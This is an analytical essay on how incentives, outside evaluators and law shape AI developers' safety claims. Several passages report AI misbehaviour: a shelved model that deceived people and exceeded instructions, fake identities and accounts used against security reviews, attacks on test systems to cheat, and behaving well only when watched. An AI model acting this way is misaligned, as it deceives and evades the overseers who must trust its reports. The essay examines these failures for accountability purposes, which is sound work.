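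This evidence shows a strong incentive to relabel research, but not how many AI safety researchers do it. Ren and colleagues name grant applications as one of three sources of safety-washing, alongside corporate public relations and the habit of treating anything from a safety team as safety research, but they give no figures for any of them.

Funders already hold much of the evidence that could settle whether safety grants change researchers' work or only how they describe it. They could remove the titles and introductions from grantees' papers, mix in earlier papers by the same people, and ask specialists which ones address a safety problem. If the specialists couldn't tell the papers written before a grant from those written after it, the grant probably changed the label more than the work. Funders could also check whether rejected applicants later submitted the same experiments to a general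 computing fund with a different first page, which would suggest that the safety framing had little bearing on the proposed research.

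## How competition and hidden effort separate the signal from the work

A researcher who retitles an old proposal knows that the work hasn't changed. But in a company with thousands of employees, safety work can drift towards what outsiders notice without anyone deciding that it should. Economists and sociologists have each explained how this happens in organisations that started out sincere.

### Rewarding one task out of two

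Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied workers who divide their attention between several tasks. In one of their examples, a test can measure how well pupils do arithmetic but not how curious they become. Teachers paid for test results will spend more time on arithmetic and less on everything else, including things they would happily have done for a flat salary. A school that values both arithmetic and curiosity may do better by not paying for results at all.

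An AI developer's safety staff face a similar choice. Suppose a developer has 100 of them. Some do work that outsiders can see, such as writing policies and raising benchmark scores. Others do work that only colleagues see, such as finding out why a model behaved strangely during training. If v people do visible work and h do hidden work, together they reduce risk by

√v + 2√h

The square roots mean that the first few people on each task achieve the most, and the 2 means that hidden work matters more. The company sincerely wants to reduce risk, but audiences also give it a reward, r, for each point of visible output, √v. It does best when

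v/h = ((1 + r)/2)²

| Reward (r) | Staff on visible work | Staff on hidden work | Visible output | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 22.4 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 21.2 |
| 3 | 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 17.9 |
| 5 | 90 | 10 | 9.5 | 15.8 |

Between the first row and the last, visible output more than doubles and risk reduction falls by 29%, even though the company cares about risk equally in every row. An audience that saw only the visible output would think the company had become much safer.

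The reward might also pay for more staff. At a reward of 3, the company would need about 156 people to reduce risk as much as 100 did without a reward. Visible work can also help with hidden work, since someone preparing a public report may discover a problem. Similarly, Anthropic (2026) credits its safety framework with leading staff to develop better filters for dangerous questions about chemical and biological weapons, because the framework made certain safeguards a condition of launching a model.

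### Two ways for policy to fail

Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations often adopt formal rules because society expects them to. The rules bring legitimacy, and with it money and staff. When a rule gets in the way of daily work, the organisation may keep it on paper, let employees work around it and discourage close inspection.

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this policy–practice decoupling. They distinguish it from means–ends decoupling, in which employees carry out a policy faithfully but it does little to achieve its purpose. They think the second kind is becoming more common, because outside pressure makes organisations implement their policies even when nobody can tell whether the policies work.

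A developer that promises to test every model and then skips a test has the first problem. Another developer might run every test it promised but have the second problem, because its tests can't catch a model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested. An inspector who compared each developer's policy with its records would catch only the first developer.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its frontier safety framework, commits the company to a roughly annual outside review of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The review is a useful check on whether Anthropic follows its own procedures, but it can't show whether those procedures make its models safe.

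### What widens the gap

In the two-task example, outsiders could correct the company's priorities if they could see the hidden work, but they usually can't see it. Even managers may struggle to tell a lazy investigation from a thorough one that found nothing.

The harm from neglected work may also come late and fall on other people. Suppose skipping an investigation saves $30 million but adds a 1% chance of a $10 billion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million. If the company would bear a tenth of that, its expected loss is $10 million, and a manager with an even chance of leaving before the disaster has only $5 million to weigh against the $30 million saved.

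Announcements of safety work widen the gap between signal and effort because a company can be rewarded before anyone does the work. OpenAI, for example, announced a superalignment team but never gave it the resources it had promised.

Competitors may gain from any delay, so a manager who asks for another month of testing has to justify the possible loss of customers as well as the cost of the tests. The company can count customers who leave more easily than accidents that didn't happen.

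All of these conditions apply to frontier AI, and three decisions from 2026 show how companies responded to them.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, quotes the company's description of the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels".

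On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed that commitment. Its new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding safeguards are now in the second group, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if a careful developer paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also says this situation had "not yet arisen", so Anthropic withdrew the promise before competition forced it to choose between pausing and breaking it.

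Anthropic had been able to keep its promise until then. It says it introduced its current level of safeguards, known as ASL-3, at reasonable cost. Higher levels might have been impossible to reach. RAND, a research organisation, judged that it was "currently not possible" to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

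The old promise was also hard to check. Anthropic's models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that they posed little risk. But passing didn't prove that the models could help someone make a weapon. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases. But as Williams and Freund point out, the policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since a declaration could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

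They also point out that the promise was weaker than many people believed. A footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second version broadened this to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic did not correct the impression that the promise was binding. Williams and Freund had always doubted that the company would pause.

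If they were right, the old policy was heading for policy–practice decoupling, and Anthropic closed the gap by weakening the policy instead of changing its practice. Williams and Freund came to think this was better than leaving in place a promise the company wouldn't keep. But an unrealistic promise can still do some good. Breaking the old one would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, and keeping it would have been a credible warning that the danger was serious. The new policy lets Anthropic report that a risk is high and explain why it is going ahead anyway.

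In return, Anthropic promised a public list of safety goals and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. Williams and Freund say no other frontier developer gives such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed. But Anthropic sets the goals and judges its own progress. It must get an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers an extremely capable model and leaves out important information. Williams and Freund suggest it could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals. In the two-task example, a minimum for hidden work would stop visible work from displacing it.

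Anthropic still promises to delay if it has, or will soon have, an extremely capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is managing the risks well and its own protections are worse. Both conditions depend on knowing what rivals are doing in secret, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack this information. A company that wanted to go ahead could therefore nearly always find enough uncertainty about its rivals to justify doing so.

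Anthropic did not weaken its existing safeguards when it made the change. It has kept revising the text, and the July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions since February. Bromley and Powell expect constant reform in organisations that can't tell whether their methods work, but it would also be normal in a field that changes this quickly.

By November, Anthropic had postponed its next large training run by about two months. The delay came nine months after it dropped a promise to pause, which had stood for more than two years without a pause. Readers of its policy would not have predicted the delay or the earlier lack of a pause.

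### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed a high level of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them.

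OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model with High capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. An internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The company therefore decides for itself what counts as sufficient. Fortune (2025) reported that, under an April 2025 update, OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risks if a rival had already released a similar one.

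Shelving the model had a commercial cost. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer event and that some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic. But OpenAI said it would build later versions on the same base model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it probably lost a month or two of sales rather than its whole investment.

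Commercial reasons alone might have justified some of that cost. A business doesn't want an agent that deceives it and exceeds its instructions, and one serious accident could have cost OpenAI more than the delay. The decision is good evidence that a failed safety test can stop a launch at OpenAI, but weaker evidence that the company would give up profit to protect people who aren't its customers.

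Jackson expected critics to call the announcement a publicity stunt to make the model sound powerful. He doubted that it was, partly because investors had been reacting badly to news about safety problems. He gave OpenAI credit for the decision but thought it "incredibly worrying" that the decision was up to OpenAI. Outsiders had to take the company's word for the test results and for its promise to fix the model without further security breaches.

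An outside test published that same day shows how much results can depend on who does the testing. On 1 September, OpenAI had called the original GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because of a test based on the Hugging Face incident. The test gave models a very hard task and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted such an attack 56% of the time, and Astra never did. But the outside test, by the UK's AI Security Institute, found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models. Jackson describes Astra creating fake identities to deceive developers and using fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

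Both results could be right, because the tests were different and the model often seemed to know that it was in a simulation. OpenAI could have run every test it promised and reported the results honestly, yet still missed behaviour that another test would reveal. This is the risk of means–ends decoupling, and it is greater when a company tests for the kind of failure it last had. OpenAI acknowledged in guidelines published on the day it shelved the newer model that safety documentation for AI is hard to make rigorous, because new problems emerge at each level of capability.

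### Slowing down alone and together

OpenAI was the first of the two companies to slow down. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused some training for two weeks to improve its security and held back some larger runs for longer. It restarted its large reinforcement learning run on 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced its pause days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down.

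When Amodei called for a slowdown a few weeks later, he wrote that AI had begun to advance much faster because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also feared that within six to twelve months, a group of agents as badly aligned as those in the Hugging Face incident might be able to take over the entire internet. Anthropic committed to the first of his three steps, which is to admit embedded evaluators. The second requires developers in democratic countries to agree on limits, and legal obstacles mean some of those limits would need government support. The third requires governments to coordinate with authoritarian states.

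OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly ties "pacing the frontier" to collective action by developers and intervention by governments. OpenAI later proposed that developers should have to show their safeguards are adequate each time AI reaches an agreed threshold. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, but has not specified the threshold or how a developer would pass.

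| Step | Who has to agree | Cost so far | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses in August | OpenAI alone | Delays to parts of Astra's development and release | Mostly OpenAI's staff |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Anthropic alone | Staff time and some secrecy | The evaluators themselves |
| Anthropic's postponed training run | Anthropic alone | About two months | Staff, and probably the evaluators |
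| Limits on the pace of AI across the industry | Other developers, and governments for some limits | None | Nobody, until the limits exist |
| Coordination with China | Governments | None | Still to be worked out |

Legum's complaint that Amodei's proposals were toothless fits the bottom two rows much better than the other rows. A promise to slow down if everyone else does requires nothing of a company until everyone else agrees, and a careless company can make it as easily as a careful one.

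A developer can still have a good reason to slow down only if its rivals do too. Suppose two developers are considering a three-month delay. If only one delays, it loses $3 billion in sales and its rival gains $2 billion. If both delay, each loses $1 billion. Each company's delay also saves both companies $1.5 billion in expected accident losses, because an accident at either could lead to restrictions on both. Each company is therefore $2 billion better off if both delay than if neither does. But a company that delays alone is $1.5 billion worse off, and its rival is $3.5 billion better off.

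In this example, each company wants its rival to delay but would rather not delay itself. A mutual promise to delay would therefore hold only if breaking it carried a penalty of more than $1.5 billion. If customers were slow to switch and a company gained only $300 million in sales when its rival delayed, it would make $1.8 billion by carrying on and $2 billion by delaying too. The promise would then hold without a penalty, provided each company could see what the other was doing.

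Outsiders can therefore learn something from whether a company helps make its own condition achievable. Embedded evaluators help, because they could eventually confirm to rivals that a developer had slowed down. OpenAI also decided to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time. This could give developers a common way to measure progress, though competitors also learn something about how fast OpenAI is improving.

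No industry-wide limit on the pace of AI development existed by early December, although Amodei mentions American moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. He also says Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe it couldn't do so safely. Anthropic could stop without any other company's agreement, but only Anthropic can say whether it believes that.

### Whether a careful company can stay at the frontier

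A pessimist could argue that none of this matters much because only companies that maximise profit can stay at the frontier. Each generation of models needs more money than the last. A developer that gives up profit for safety attracts less investment, buys less computing power and falls behind, even if its leaders are sincere. The companies that still train the best models will be those that gave up the least profit.

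Small sacrifices could add up quickly. If two developers start with equal computing power, and the careful one's grows 2.25-fold each year while its rival's grows 2.5-fold, the careful developer will have 73% as much after three years.

The economist Armen Alchian made a general version of this argument in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), but he argued that companies need only some profit to survive, not the maximum. A developer with a good product and patient investors can therefore make some sacrifices and survive, though how many depends on how close its rivals are.

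Amodei argues the opposite, that a careful company at the front can improve the others. Rivals can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, its analysis of risks can help the public oversee the industry, and competition for recruits and customers encourages imitation. The developer in the example would keep up with its rival if its reputation brought in about 11% more computing power each year. But reputation helps careful companies only if careless ones can't get the same reputation with less effort.

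The history of Anthropic's policy gives each side some support. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies introduced similar filters against biological weapons. Anthropic had found these measures manageable, but it argued that a company acting alone would fall behind if it adopted safeguards that might require a long pause. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that they will now use its revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adopting its new reports.

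GPT-6.1 Astra counts against the strictest version of the pessimistic argument, since OpenAI gave up a launch and stayed at the frontier. But a company that cared only about profit might have made the same decision. The case also gives little support to Amodei's argument, because nothing suggests OpenAI was copying a more careful rival. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August, Anthropic was still saying it had no need to slow down.

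The calls to slow down suggest how long a delay OpenAI and Anthropic may be willing to accept voluntarily. Both accepted delays of a few weeks or months on their own, but made anything longer depend on their rivals or on governments. A profit-maximiser and a careful company that feared being overtaken could both behave this way. They would act differently only if they had to choose between a safeguard and their place at the frontier, and neither company has yet faced that choice in public.

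## What makes a false safety claim expensive

A developer that has to choose between a safeguard and its place at the frontier may choose in private and then describe the choice however it likes. Embedded evaluators and whistleblowers discourage false descriptions mostly by making them more likely to be discovered, while regulators and courts do so mostly by making the consequences worse.

### Evaluators inside the company

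Amodei's September essay called for embedded evaluators who would verify that a developer keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. He cited supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. But bank supervisors have government backing, while an evaluator who finds that an AI company broke a promise can do little except publish the finding.

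Anthropic has given up some control over what METR publishes. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Anthropic could veto the review or redact any of it, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic redacted nothing. An October agreement removed the veto but kept a narrower power to redact, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*.

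That power still matters. Three weeks after Anthropic announced the agreement, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe what was missing, so readers know how much they have to rely on METR's judgment.

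The assessment also showed why access is useful. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document expressed less certainty, giving a central estimate just below two and describing a figure above two as "plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public statement wasn't false, but it left out a doubt that outsiders could not have found without reading the private version.

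METR has also criticised Anthropic while depending on it for access. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion anyway because of other evidence.

### OpenAI's narrower agreements

Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access". Many safety researchers think the agreements the company announced in November fall far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

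| Agreement | What the evaluators examine | What limits their report |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks from Anthropic's AI, with access like that of its own risk teams | Redactions in set categories, which Anthropic interprets |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models might covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice; six people for four months | Redactions of confidential information; limits on using what employees say |
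| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a later test of its monitoring is planned | OpenAI's general rules on redaction and delay |
| OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests, for six weeks | Redactions of non-public information; nothing on models used only internally |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

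Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. Its staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

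Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also bar it from publishing information from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored an alarm. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo finds no other evidence, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't publish the engineer's claim.

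OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also insisted on the right to explain its working conditions publicly, which it calls "meta-transparency" in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and it has used that right. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported on 4 December that Apollo considers the limits on its access too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Apollo's head of research said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

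OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's September principles for outside assessments included time to fix problems before findings are published. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but for a broken promise it mainly gives the company time to prepare an answer and perhaps launch the product.

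METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, according to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. By August, it had raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months, according to its list of updates. OpenAI pays for Transluce's computing but not for its work, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Other evaluators have more at stake. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire refused. Anthropic is working with the consulting firm Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it might lose more from a quarrel with a leading developer than it would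 earn from evaluation.

Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the company for access. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and had to approve each person Transluce sent. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's answers, and can take a dispute to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI and Anthropic both admit evaluators voluntarily. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, wrote before the October terms that METR had no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. He also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

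This criticism underrates publicity, since a company that expelled METR after a harsh report would have to explain why. But the company could instead let a six-week agreement lapse and choose a gentler evaluator next time, and evaluators would know this while writing their reports.

### What changed when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from factories in Gujarat, India, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement over two years at about half of 473 plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent independent engineers to repeat some of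 the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many auditors wrote down a number slightly below the limit.

Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant. Some worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference came from the incentives rather than from hiring more honest people. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of reductions by the worst polluters, which faced the greatest regulatory risk.

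METR and Transluce don't charge the developers they evaluate, which removes part of the problem found in Gujarat. But developers still choose their evaluators, and nobody routinely repeats the evaluators' work. A government institute could check that work by rerunning a random sample of tests. Assigning evaluators at random would be harder, because there are only a handful of AI developers and few evaluators with the right skills, and a specialist in monitoring can't easily replace one in interpretability. The Gujarat experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much removing the fee alone would have achieved.

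The factories also had reason to respond because a regulator read the reports and could shut them down. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions about AI development. Anthropic planned to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

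### What the law can fine

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow their frameworks. It also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, and bans large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban covers blog posts and interviews as well as formal reports, so it includes claims that securities law usually doesn't cover unless investors relied on them. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time are exempt.

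Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The attorney general can demand internal documents during an investigation, but the public sees much less. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary of safety incidents without naming the companies.

An early dispute showed how hard a framework can be to enforce. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework seemed to require for a model with High hacking ability. OpenAI said it had complied. It called the wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were meant for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. No fine under the act appears to have been announced by early December.

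European law relies less on what a company has promised. Under the AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test the models, protect them from theft, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and report serious incidents. One way to comply is to follow a voluntary code, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Signatories send a safety framework and a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office, and publish summaries when doing so would help manage the risk.

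Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from AI developers, test their models itself, and order them to withdraw a model. It can fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Giving the Commission misleading information is also an offence. The Commission doesn't appear to have fined a developer under these powers yet.

In May, Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year, which gives a sense of how much such fines would hurt a leading developer.

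| Law | Highest fine | How long $47 billion a year takes to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 11 minutes |
| New York, RAISE Act | $3 million for a repeat violation | 34 minutes |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of annual revenue, here $1.41 billion | 11 days |
| California consumer law | $2,500 per violation, here $250 million for 100,000 violations | 2 days |

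Suppose a false claim costs $2 million to make and would bring in $100 million. By the checking formula, California's $1 million fine would deter it only if checks caught about 97% of such claims, whereas the European maximum would deter it if they caught 6.5%. In practice, the Californian fine would come with bad publicity and perhaps other lawsuits, which would probably hurt more than the fine. Regulators also rarely impose the maximum.

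### Employees who report a false claim

A regulator may never suspect a false claim unless somebody inside the company reports it. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for reporting a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act, to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. It can't use a contract to silence them either. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on how the company is handling their report.

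Other employees have less specific protection. A product engineer who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government can rely on California's general whistleblower law, but it doesn't cover reports of practices that are dangerous though legal. Neither law gives general protection to employees who take concerns to the press.

SB 53's list of recipients also leaves out independent evaluators. Whatever the facts of Korbak's dispute with OpenAI over METR, a safety researcher who wants to correct something a company has told its evaluator can't rely on this part of the act. Adding approved evaluators to the list would be a small change and would help them learn which questions to ask.

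The European Union's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They also protect some people who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act on a report or the danger is imminent.

Legal protection doesn't remove the personal financial cost of reporting. An employee with $40 million in shares who expects a scandal to halve their price would expect to lose $20 million by reporting it, even if the company never retaliates. SB 53 lets an employee who wins in court recover legal fees but offers no share of the fine, and a share of $1 million wouldn't offset that loss.

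### Consumer law and the companies' own warnings

SB 53's ban on false statements covers only catastrophic risk. A company that misleads parents about whether a chatbot is safe for children can instead be sued under consumer law, which is the basis of the suit eight state attorneys general brought against OpenAI in October.

Penalties under consumer law can grow large because a court may count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. A penalty of that size is a much stronger deterrent than one of $1 million, but consumer law works best against specific claims that customers relied on.

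In November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's consumer laws against unfair business practices, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, and they cite warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

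A company that tells the public its technology might be catastrophic can't comfortably argue in the suit that the danger is imaginary. It will have to argue that it is managing a real danger, and the plaintiffs may then be able to demand evidence of how.

But the suit could also punish executives for honesty, since one who had kept quiet about the same danger would have given the plaintiffs less to quote. If the court treats warnings as admissions, lawyers will advise companies to stop issuing warnings, and the public will lose information that is already scarce. An order to stop development would also apply to every defendant, whether or not its safety claims were true, so it would give no defendant a reason to make its claims more accurate.

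### When penalties lead to weaker promises

The same problem affects promises. Suppose a developer is considering whether to promise to finish a set of safety tests before every launch. The gain in reputation would be worth $20 million, but there is a 10% chance that something unforeseen will force the developer to break the promise. If breaking it costs $100 million, the expected cost is $10 million and the promise is worth making. If breaking it costs $300 million, the expected cost is $30 million, and even a sincere developer will either not make the promise or add "where practicable".

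The timing suggests that legal penalties weren't the main reason companies weakened their safety frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its framework so that it could take rivals' releases into account. In May, about a week before launching its first model under ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Both changes came before California passed SB 53 that September.

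Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. This fits the theory better, since the old promise had just become legally binding. But Anthropic said it dropped the promise because it couldn't sensibly pause alone, and a $1 million fine would have been trivial next to the cost of a pause. The company may have cared more about the embarrassment of breaking the law than about the fine. The public record doesn't settle why Anthropic dropped the promise, though its internal discussions might.

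The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute is better evidence that companies benefit from vague wording. If OpenAI had clearly stated in its framework which models needed the disputed safeguards, either the accusation or the defence would have failed. A company watching the dispute would learn that ambiguous wording is safer.

Critics can create the same incentive without any law. Mowshowitz thinks people should be glad that OpenAI voluntarily let evaluators in, but should also make clear that the terms don't meet Altman's pledge. If critics attacked a partial step as harshly as no step at all, the next company might offer nothing. But if they ignored the gap, a chief executive could get credit for a generous pledge and then deliver much less.

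A law can reduce this problem by setting minimum duties, as the EU does, that apply even if a company leaves them out of its framework. Because tests become outdated quickly, these duties would have to be fairly general or easy to update.

Lawmakers could also make it harder for companies to withdraw promises at the last moment. SB 53 lets a developer publish a weaker framework up to 30 days after changing it. If a law had required 60 days' notice and kept the old promise in force for any model already in training, a change like Anthropic's in May 2025 could not have applied to a launch a week later. Companies would need an exception for promises that turned out to be harmful, and someone outside the company would have to approve each use of it.

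Penalties should be heavier for lying about the past than for missing a target. An honest company can't be sure it will meet a target, but it can always report accurately which tests it ran, so a large fine for false reports gives it no reason to say less than the law requires. SB 53 nearly does the opposite, because its good-faith exception covers inaccurate statements but not a company's failure to follow its own safety framework.

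Finally, evaluators could state, for each promise in a framework, whether they could tell if the company broke it. They could tell with "We will test every model for biological risks before release," but not with "We will apply appropriate safeguards where practicable." A company that relied on such vague wording would then no longer get as much credit as one that made a commitment evaluators could check.
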